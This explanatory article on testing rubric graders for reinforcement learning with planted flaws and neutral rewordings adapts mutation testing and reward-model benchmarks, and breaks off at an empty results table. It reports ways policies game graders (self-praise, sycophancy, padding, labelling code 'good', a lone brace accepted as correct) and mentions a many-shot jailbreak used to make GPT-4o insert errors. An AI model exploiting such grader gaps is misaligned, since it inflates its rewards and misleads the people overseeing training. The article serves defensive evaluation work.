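# Stress-testing rubric graders with flawed and altered answers before training

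## Why a rubric grader is tested with flawed answers before training

A rubric grader is a language model that scores another model's answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developers use rubric graders when a program can't check the answers the way a test suite checks code. An explanation of a medical treatment, for example, has to be judged on accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety at once. The grader receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met. In evaluations, developers use the resulting score to compare models. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that the model is trained to maximize, so the grader's mistakes shape what the model learns. To test the grader before training, testers give it answers with deliberate flaws and answers altered without changing their content, then check that the flaws lower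 the score and the other alterations leave it the same.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues introduced the training method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025). Work from 2024 had already used natural-language rules as rewards for safe behaviour, as Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Gunjal and colleagues gave every question its own rubric. Two OpenAI models wrote the criteria from a reference answer, averaging about 7.5 per question, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The team did this for about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model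 trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion carries a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

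The result lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase a pitfall positively ("avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight, which produces the same number. They also tried a variant in which the grader sees the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. This did somewhat better in their experiments, but it does not show which criterion earned or lost the points, so a tester has less information.

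For example, the table shows the points that three answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" should earn under a rubric with four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Full answer | Lattice explanation reversed | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than water and takes up about 9% more volume | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
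| Water is densest near 4 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The answer blames trapped air | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 15 | | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The answer in the fourth column states that hydrogen bonds pull molecules closer together in ice than in liquid water. The opposite is true, so the answer loses the 4 points for the lattice and should score 11/15. The density criterion requires two facts, so an answer that gives only one does not meet it.

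An empty answer earns 4/15 because it does not blame trapped air. That is more than an answer that gives the 4 °C fact and then blames trapped air, which earns 2/15. This result follows from the formula rather than from a grader mistake, and anyone who writes negative criteria should expect it.

### How training magnifies one wrong score

During training, the model, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same question (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' work), and the grader scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and answers that score below it less probable. Because this adjustment uses only the score, a habit that earns undeserved points becomes more common over thousands of questions, just as good explanations do.

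Both Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns each reward into an *advantage*, a signed number that sets how hard training pushes towards or away from an answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers about ice, all with the lattice explanation reversed. Correct grading gives each of them 11/15. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the grader wrongly gives one answer 15/15, the mean rises to 11.5/15 and the standard deviation is about 1.32/15. That answer is 3.5/15 above the mean, so its advantage is 3.5 ÷ 1.32, or about 2.65. The other seven are each 0.5/15 below the mean and receive about −0.38, so everything the policy learns from this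 group comes from the grader's error.

The size of the error doesn't affect the result of this calculation. If the wrong score exceeds the other seven by a gap d, it lies 7d/8 above the mean, and the standard deviation is √7 × d/8, so the ratio is always √7. A wrong credit on the 2-point criterion about 4 °C would affect the policy as strongly as one on the 5-point criterion about density. The rubric writer chose those weights to separate important criteria from minor ones, but they no longer do that in a group like this.

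*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact advantage depends on how the software computes the standard deviation, and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight and lowers the advantage from 2.65 to about 2.47. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation at all, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, describes a setting for this. The favoured answer would then have an advantage of 3.5/15, or about 0.23, and a smaller error would produce a smaller advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division where rewards were noisy and close together. The amplification does not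 always ruin a training run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives a similar effect for fractional rewards but treats it as a worst case, since one of its models trained well despite it.

Most groups are also more varied than eight equal answers. If the other seven score 15, 13, 13, 11, 9, 9 and 8 out of 15, an answer that deserves 11 has an advantage of about −0.06, and training leaves it more or less alone. If the grader wrongly gives that answer 15, its advantage rises to 1.30, which is half the advantage in the uniform group but still enough for training to favour it. Wrong credit has the largest effect on hard questions, where few other answers earn credit. Lyu and colleagues put the advantage of an accepted answer at 1.7 to 2.0 on their hard problems and at 0.7 to 0.8 on their easy ones.

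### False positives, false negatives and three faults

A grader makes a false positive when it credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, and a false negative when it refuses credit for one that the answer does meet. The arithmetic above applies to both errors. If seven full answers score 15/15 and the grader wrongly marks an eighth down to 11/15, that answer receives an advantage of −√7. Over a long training run, false negatives probably become rarer, because the policy drops the wording that the grader failed to recognise, while false positives probably become more common, because the policy produces more of what earned the undeserved credit. Negative criteria reverse the effect of each error on the score. Wrongly marking "blames trapped air" as met deducts 4 points, while overlooking it in an answer that does blame trapped air leaves the score 4 points too high.

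Mahmoud and colleagues measured both kinds of error by comparing several graders with the majority vote of three frontier models. The panel is a stronger reference than the graders but can still be wrong. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. On medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, matched the panel on 92.1% of criteria, with 4.8% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 82.9%, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini's false positives rose to 19.8%.

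These percentages are shares of all criteria, which makes the better grader look safer than it is. Training rewards credits, so the relevant figure is the share of credits that are wrong. If a grader with 92% agreement credits 30 of every 100 criteria and 4.8 of those credits are false, about one credit in six is wrong. The training runs produced similar results. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, all three panel models rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that the policy had newly gained credit for.

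A wrong score can come from three faults, and each needs its own repair.

*The grader misapplies a criterion.* An answer says that ice is less dense than water but omits the 9% figure. The grader credits the density criterion anyway, so the answer scores 15/15 instead of 10/15. The rubric is sound, and the fix is to change the grader's instructions, word the criterion more clearly or use a better model.

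*The rubric omits something important.* If the full answer also said "for the same reason, ice sinks in seawater", a flawless grader would still give it 15/15, because no criterion covers that claim. The claim is false, since seawater is denser than fresh water and ice floats higher in it. Replacing the grader would not help, because somebody has to add a criterion. Such gaps are likely wherever a rubric mostly lists things to include. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or free of some fault.

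*The grader reacts to changes that do not matter.* It can score one answer above another that states the same facts, just because the first ends by praising its own rigour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, sycophancy and length among the habits that policies exploit in rubric-based training. A grader can also wrongly deny credit for a correct explanation because it is in a bulleted list.

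It can be hard to tell whether a grader has misapplied a criterion or reacted to something irrelevant. For example, a confident tone may lead the grader to credit an answer for a lattice explanation it doesn't contain, which looks like a misreading of the criterion. A tester can distinguish the two by grading the same incomplete answer with and without the confident tone.

### Why agreement with experts can miss all three

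The obvious way to check a grader is to have experts mark ordinary answers against the rubric and count how often the grader agrees with them. A grader that fails this check should not be used for training, but passing it is weaker evidence that the grader is reliable than it seems.

Ordinary answers contain few examples of the mistakes that a grader overlooks. Suppose the policy reverses the lattice explanation in one answer in a thousand. A sample of 200 answers has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such case, and a single case would barely change the agreement rate. Each training run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers. At the same rate, the reversed explanation would appear about 77 times in a run, before reward made it more common.

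The graders in that study show that a grader can be accurate on the policy's own answers and still be easy to fool. They had a simpler job than a rubric grader because they only compared the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, which is like applying a rubric with a single criterion. The six graders that Lyu and colleagues measured on the policy's own answers reached accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99. One of them, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had an accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. The model its developers had built it from was less accurate, at 0.933, but accepted the same two strings on only 13% and 37% of problems, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that was easier to fool.

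Comparing the grader's marks with the experts' also misses omissions in the rubric. The experts mark the same criteria as the grader, so both give the seawater answer 15/15. The comparison would reveal the omission only if the experts also judged the answer as a whole, without the rubric.

A grader's reaction to an irrelevant feature, such as length, can go unnoticed when that feature correlates with quality. In an ordinary sample, longer answers may well be more complete, in which case a grader that favours length will agree with experts most of the time. The agreement breaks down once the policy learns to add length without content. While length and content rise together, testing more ordinary answers can't show which one the grader rewards, so testers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

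### Flawed and neutral variants

To do this, a tester starts with a base answer of known quality and changes it in one respect. A *flawed variant* has a known defect and should score lower. A *neutral variant* has different wording or layout but the same content, and should score the same. For the ice question, the base is the full answer. A copy with the lattice explanation reversed should drop from 15/15 to 11/15, while a copy that presents the same facts as a bulleted list should stay at 15/15. Because the tester made the change, they can work out the right score from the rubric, regardless of how often the defect appears in ordinary answers. The seawater copy is worse than the base, but the current rubric gives both 15/15, so the tester examines the rubric before the grader.

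Testing a grader requires both flawed and neutral variants. A grader that gave every answer 15/15 would pass all the neutral tests and fail every flawed one. If a grader instead took points off for any unfamiliar wording, it would catch many flawed variants, and only the neutral ones would reveal the problem.

Researchers have tested rubric graders on deliberately worsened answers from the beginning. Gunjal and colleagues took HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version of each, for instance by removing a warning or adding an outdated fact. They screened the results by hand, which left 3,027 pairs, and counted how often a grader scored the original higher. Graders of every size did better with a rubric than without one, and the smallest gained the most. The test was useful for comparing grading with and without a rubric, but it was too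 coarse to find individual weaknesses. One rewrite could damage accuracy, structure and tone together, so when a grader missed a pair, researchers could not tell which criterion had failed. The set also had no neutral variants, so they could not tell whether a grader marked down harmless changes.

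## Planning the tests: what software mutation testing offers

Software developers face a similar problem in judging their tests. If a program passes every test, the program may be correct or the tests may be too weak to find its faults. Mutation testing helps to tell these apart. A tester makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault into each, runs the tests and counts how many faults they catch. Because each copy contains a single fault, the tester also knows exactly which faults the tests missed. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) sets out the reasoning behind the method, and *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data* (Budd, 1980) credits Lipton with the original idea.

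### How mutation testing works

Each faulty copy is a *mutant*. The rule for making it, such as "delete a statement" or "replace < with >", is a *mutation operator*. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that passes every test *survives* and points to a kind of mistake the tests would also miss in real code.

*Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, illustrates this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers: if a < b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b. Suppose the only test checks that the function returns 1 for a = 2 and b = 1. A mutant that always returns b also gives 1, so it survives. A further test with a = 1 and b = 2 kills it, because the mutant returns 2. Another mutant replaces < with ≤. That only matters when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one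 the function returns. No test can kill this mutant, because it behaves exactly like the original. It is an *equivalent mutant*, and testers leave such mutants out of the final figure:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people inspect the surviving mutants or accept some error. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) considers the share negligible for mutants written by language models and leaves the equivalent ones in.

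Real faults are often larger than one changed symbol, so the method depends on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write programs that are correct or nearly so. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, describe a programmer who understands the task well and whose program, if wrong, is "close" to the right one. The *coupling effect* is the claim that tests that uncover simple errors are also good at uncovering complex ones. If both hold, a tester can learn a lot from small faults without imagining every large one.

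### Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

Andrews and two co-authors (2005) concluded that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. However, only one of the programs they studied contained real faults.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without the one test that exposes the fault. If mutants behave like real faults, adding that test should also kill more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. For another 10%, the team thought better operators would have produced a matching mutant. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 17%, most often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm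 and had to rewrite it. The team also generated some 35,000 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) replied in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the size of a test suite explains most of this correlation. A suite with more tests kills more mutants and finds more faults, whether or not the two are otherwise related. They studied about 300 real faults in C and Java programs and sampled 10,000 test suites at a time. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

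Yet a very high mutation score was useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by 11 percentage points on average in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. They showed no significant gain for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. The correlations were so weak because most mutants added noise to the score. Most real faults had at least one mutant that failed nearly the same tests, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the fault under study.

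More recent work tries to produce more of the useful mutants. Wang and colleagues gave a language model examples of similar real bugs before asking it for new ones, and fine-tuned open models on mutants that had matched real bugs. They evaluated the method on 1,991 Java bugs. For 92.61% of them, the tests that exposed the real bug also caught the generated mutants, compared with 57.86% and 31.99% for two earlier language-model methods. But the average similarity between a mutant and its real bug, measured by which tests each one failed, rose only from about 26% to 38%.

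This evidence supports using planted flaws to find a grader's weaknesses and to compare two versions of a grader. It doesn't show that a grader that detects 90% of planted flaws will catch 90% of what the policy does wrong. It also suggests basing the mutation operators on mistakes that the policy, or a model like it, has already made.

### From programs to answers

Most of the method carries over directly.

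| Mutation testing | Testing a grader |
|---|---|
| Original program | Base answer |
| Test suite | Rubric and grader together |
| Mutation operator | Operator, such as "reverse the stated cause" |
| Mutant | Flawed variant |
| Killed mutant | Flawed variant that scores sufficiently lower than its base |
| Surviving mutant | Flawed variant that keeps its score, or nearly |
| Equivalent mutant | Intended flaw that did no harm |
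| Mutation score | Detection rate |

The rubric and the grader together correspond to the test suite because either can let a flaw through. The rubric, for example, let through the false claim about seawater.

Equivalent mutants can make a good grader appear to miss flaws. Unlike neutral variants, which are meant to be harmless, they are harmless by accident. Suppose a tester asks a language model to change the figure in "about 9% more volume", and the model writes "about one-eleventh more volume", which is the same amount. A good grader will leave the score at 15/15, and a tester who counts the variant as flawed will wrongly record a miss. Somebody therefore has to check that each flawed variant really is worse.

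The base answer needs a check too. In mutation testing, the original program passes all the tests before anyone alters it. If a grader already denies the full answer credit on the lattice criterion, reversing the explanation can't lower the score any further, so the pair doesn't show whether the grader catches reversed explanations. The tester should therefore grade the base answer first and look into any missing credit before making variants from it.

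The analogy is weaker in three respects.

*Graders are noisy.* A software test normally gives the same result every time, and Just and colleagues removed generated tests that didn't. A grader may credit a criterion on one reading of an answer and refuse it on the next. A grader that ignored the answer and credited the lattice criterion half the time at random would credit the base and refuse the flawed variant in a quarter of all pairs, which looks like a detection rate of 25%. In another quarter it would do the opposite. Testers therefore need to count rises in credit as well as falls, and to grade the same answer more than once.

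*Quality comes in degrees.* A software test passes or fails, but a flaw in an answer should lower the score by a particular number of points. Reversing the lattice explanation should lower it by 4. If the score falls by 5 because the grader accepted the reversed explanation and refused the density criterion, the grader has made two mistakes. It helps to write down in advance which criterion should change and how far the total should fall.

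*The policy adapts to the grader.* Programmers don't usually try to get faults past their tests, whereas training makes a policy produce more of whatever the grader wrongly credits. An experiment by Kiele and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could matter. They asked language models to put a subtle bug into short Python programs, with or without showing them the existing tests. A bug counted if it passed those tests but failed a much larger hidden set. On one collection of problems, the models succeeded 87.7% of the time when they could see the tests and 12.2% when they couldn't; on another, the rates were 79.1% and 23.0%. The bugs failed a similar share of the hidden tests in both conditions, so seeing the tests helped the models target gaps in them rather than write subtler bugs. A policy in training doesn't normally see the rubric, but it receives thousands of scores that carry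 information about the rubric's gaps.

Adaptation also undermines the competent programmer hypothesis. One of Lyu and colleagues' graders accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer. The brace is far from correct, and no operator that makes small changes to a good explanation would produce it. A plan for testing a grader should therefore include a few variants that are bad in every way.

### A trial on judges of class diagrams

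*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applies mutation testing to language models that judge domain class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a piece of software, their properties and the relationships between them. Each model reads a diagram and a written description of the system, then lists what is wrong with the diagram. The task resembles rubric grading in that several different diagrams can be acceptable.

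The team wrote 11 operators. Five used fixed rules, for example to remove a class or reverse a relationship. The other six used a language model to add something plausible but wrong, such as a technical detail that doesn't belong in the diagram. Applied to 50 diagrams, the operators produced 547 mutants. The team tested six judge configurations (three models with two prompts each). They counted a mutant as killed if a small text-similarity model rated any issue on the judge's list as close enough in meaning to a description of the planted defect. Overall, the judges killed 82.4% of the mutants.

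To check whether these kill ratios were meaningful, the team also evaluated the judges by hand. Four annotators with modelling expertise labelled 428 issues that the judges had reported on ten unaltered diagrams, with two annotators per issue. The two agreed on only 65% of the issues, and another annotator had to settle the rest. Krippendorff's α was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Planted defects avoid much, but not all, of this difficulty because the tester knows what changed. The team inspected 79 difficult mutants and found 10 in which the change did little harm.

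| Judge | Reported issues that were valid | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 31.6% | 73.4% |
| More detailed prompt, all models | 48.6% | 87.0% |
| Shorter prompt, all models | 26.9% | 77.7% |

Both methods ranked the three models in the same order and scored the more detailed prompt higher. Across the six configurations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.624 and ranked 11 of the 15 pairs the same way. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two random rankings of six items would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the manual method measured how many of the judge's complaints were justified, while the mutants measured how many known defects it found.

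The difference matters for GPT-5 mini, which killed almost as many mutants as GPT-5.3-Codex, although nearly two-thirds of its complaints about unaltered diagrams were invalid. Delcourt and colleagues warn that a judge can raise its kill ratio by reporting more issues, because each one is another chance to match the planted defect. If each irrelevant complaint had a 5% chance of matching, a judge that listed 20 of them would be credited with finding the defect 64% of the time without having noticed it. List length distorts the comparison of kill ratios much as test suite size distorted the correlations in Papadakis and colleagues' study.

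The overall figure also hid large differences between operators. The judges caught 97.8% of properties from an unrelated subject but only 62.3% of missing ones. A tester could raise the average by adding more of the easy mutants. This is a reason to report a grader's detection rate separately for each flaw family.

### Comparing each flaw with its own base

A rubric grader can gain from being harsh in a similar way, even though it doesn't write a free list of complaints. If it denies nearly every answer credit for the lattice criterion, it will also deny credit to the reversed explanation. Comparing each flawed variant with its own base answer corrects for this.

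In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much this comparison matters for judges of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A scripted agent correctly handled refund requests at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then changed one step in each transcript, for instance by issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The test set had 100 clean transcripts and 300 faulty ones. Mohammadi calculated the share of faults each judge flagged and its *paired discrimination*, which is the share of faulty transcripts it flagged minus the share of their clean originals it flagged.

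| Judge | Faulty transcripts flagged | Clean transcripts flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.163 |
| Same model, sees and checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.829 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, sees and checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.012 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has the highest detection rate, but it flagged almost everything. Detection rate is also misleading, though less obviously, for the judge that saw only the request and reply. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so this judge received the same text for the faulty transcript as for the clean one. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each of these types, because it flagged some replies even when the transcript was clean. Subtracting its average on clean transcripts (33%) from its average on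 faulty ones (61.3%) would not have corrected for this, as the difference is well above 0.163. More of the faults came from the kinds of request where this judge already tended to flag clean replies, and only pairing each faulty transcript with its clean version accounts for that.

Mohammadi's results also show that each operator needs several wordings, and ideally several base answers. One fault type added an invented promise to the reply, in one of four wordings. The judge that checked every step caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 attempts. A tester who had used only the voucher wording would have concluded that the judge catches invented promises.

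The grader's technical setup can also change its decisions. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its decision changed on 111 of 400 transcripts. Developers should test the grader on the setup they will use in training.

Planted faults were also easier to catch than some natural ones. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 support desk requests, and an automatic checker found 13 faulty transcripts, all of which stopped too early. In the rerun, the judge that checked every step flagged 6 of these 13, but 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the planted faults. The numbers are small and the same model served as both agent and judge, but the result is a good reason to read some of the policy's own answers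 before choosing the operators.

### A plan for the ice question

The table below applies these ideas to the question "Why does ice float on water?" Every variant starts from the full answer, which should score 15/15.

Several rows delete the lattice explanation and add something that might distract the grader. These rows should score the same as the row that only deletes it. One row combines two flaws to check whether a grader that catches each alone also catches them together. The last two rows are neutral variants.

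| Flaw family | Operator | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Delete the 9% figure but keep the statement that ice is less dense | −5 (10/15) |
| Missing fact | Delete the sentence about 4 °C | −2 (13/15) |
| Missing explanation | Delete the lattice explanation | −4 (11/15) |
| Wrong number | Change 9% to 19% | −5 (10/15) |
| Reversed cause | State that hydrogen bonds pull the molecules closer together in ice | −4 (11/15) |
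| Forbidden claim | Add that trapped air makes ice float | −4 (11/15) |
| Two flaws together | Reverse the lattice explanation and blame trapped air | −8 (7/15) |
| Padding | Delete the lattice explanation and restate the density facts twice | −4 (11/15) |
| Confident tone | Delete the lattice explanation and call the answer complete and definitive | −4 (11/15) |
| False citation | Delete the lattice explanation and cite an invented journal article | −4 (11/15) |
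| Error outside the rubric | Add that ice sinks in seawater | 0 (15/15) until the rubric has a criterion for it |
| No real answer | Replace the whole text with an opening brace | −11 (4/15) |
| None: new format | Present the same facts as a bulleted list | 0 (15/15) |
| None: new wording | Paraphrase every sentence without changing a fact | 0 (15/15) |

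## Borrowing from reward model robustness benchmarks

The plan for the ice question combines flaws that should lower the score with rewordings that shouldn't change it. Researchers have built large collections of both to test *reward models*, which developers also use to supply the reward in training. A reward model typically learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a single number, without a rubric.

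Testers can copy two designs from these benchmarks. The first is the *minimal pair*, two answers that differ in one decisive detail. The reward model must score the better one higher, and testers can create flawed variants in the same way. The second is the *transformed input*, a reworded or reformatted copy with the same meaning. The reward model must rank the answers in the same order as before, and testers can use this design for neutral variants.

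*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal pair about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The two answers are identical except that the correct one names quantum superposition as the idea behind the experiment and the wrong one names quantum entanglement. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which counts as a success on the usual test. But the wrong answer's score rose to 4.66 when it gained a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

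### Transformed inputs: reWordBench

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, started from RewardBench, a standard set of 2,985 questions that each come with a better and a worse answer. They wrote 28 transformations in three groups:

- Nine *controlled* transformations use fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks before and after the question and each answer.
- Ten *naturalistic* transformations imitate the variation and noise of everyday text. In one, a language model paraphrases everything, so that "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin".
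- Nine *domain-targeted* transformations apply to code, maths or safety questions. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Comments don't affect what a program does.

For each transformation, the team counted how often a reward model scored the better answer higher, before and after transforming the pairs it applies to, and calculated the difference. They compared rankings instead of scores because few transformations are perfectly neutral. Quotation marks around an answer make it slightly uglier, which might justify a lower score, but they affect both answers alike and so shouldn't change the order.

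The team tested ten of the leading reward models on RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy of two of them before and after some of the transformations. The 8-billion-parameter model scores each answer separately, while the 70-billion-parameter model reads both and names the better one.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
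| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap the format of the final answer in maths | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Label correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Append the other program where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

The "good" and "bad" comments caused the largest drop, from 96% to 10% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Another model fell from 91% to 8% on safety questions placed inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

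In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. A reward model could therefore pick the right solution by its layout, and swapping the two formats lowered several models' accuracy. Someone testing a rubric grader can easily create the same problem. If one language model writes all the base answers and another writes all the flawed variants, the grader may separate them by style and appear to detect the flaws.

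Transformations can also raise accuracy. QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 70% of the Python pairs correctly in their original form and 91% after the team added "# bad" to every line of both programs. The comments carry no information about which program works, so the gain indicates instability just as a loss would.

Not every transformation is worth copying. Eight of the 28 change only the question, for instance by encoding it in a simple cipher or wrapping it in a jailbreak. A policy in training writes answers, not questions, so these tests are less useful for finding exploits it could learn. Changes to the answer are more relevant, since a policy could easily learn to label its own code "good". Some of the naturalistic transformations also damage the meaning. For example, converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". This kind of damage affects both answers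 in a pair, so their ranking may not change, but a rubric grader would be right to refuse credit for a fact that had become unreadable.

### Training scores of paraphrases to agree

Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model. Ordinary training on scored answers penalises the squared difference between the model's score and a target score. They added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

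loss = (score of answer − target score)² + α × (score of answer − score of paraphrase)²

The constant α sets the strength of the added penalty, and the team mostly used 10. Suppose an answer already has its target score of 0.8 but its paraphrase scores 0.6. The first term is zero and the second is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, so training still pulls the two scores together. The table compares the accuracy of a model trained this way with that of a conventionally trained one, before and after the reWordBench transformations.

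| Part of RewardBench | Conventional training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains subtler conversations, the penalty roughly halved the drop, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by only 3.6 points. On safety questions, the penalised model was less accurate on both the original and transformed pairs, even though its drop was smaller. Reports of a drop should therefore include both accuracies.

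The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop under the other transformations shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop under paraphrasing barely changed. The team also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to a question, and another language model preferred the robust model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. The method requires access to the grader's weights, so it doesn't help a developer who can only prompt a commercial model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train on flawed pairs as well as neutral ones.

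### Subtle errors in three styles: RM-Bench

Paraphrasing both answers tests whether a reward model is consistent, but not whether it prefers a well-styled answer to a correct one. Liu and colleagues tested the latter with 1,327 questions on general knowledge, maths, code and safety.

They made the wrong answers differently in each subject. For general questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then insert factual errors into it. GPT-4o would normally avoid doing this, so they used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt filled with examples of the unwanted behaviour. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error, and the team dropped any question that failed either check. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect solution, using known answers and software tests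 to tell them apart. For safety, they paired refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers from an uncensored model. They also paired helpful answers to harmless but alarming-sounding questions with needless refusals.

Only the general questions, about a tenth of the set, have answers that are close to minimal pairs. Two independent solutions to a maths problem can differ in method, length and notation as well as in the result. A tester who wants to know which criterion a grader misapplies should edit an existing answer, as the team did for the general questions.

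The team then produced three versions of every answer. The original was detailed and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version and summarised that to make a concise one. With three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one, there are nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
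|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy covers the cells where the styles match, and hard accuracy covers those where the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that responded only to length and formatting would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

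The styles match only approximately. For the general questions, the detailed plain version averaged 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) when correct and 406 when wrong. So even some "normal" comparisons gave the wrong answer an advantage in length.

In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. On the hard comparisons in maths it managed 28.4%. These figures are now out of date, as the results collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) show:

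| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
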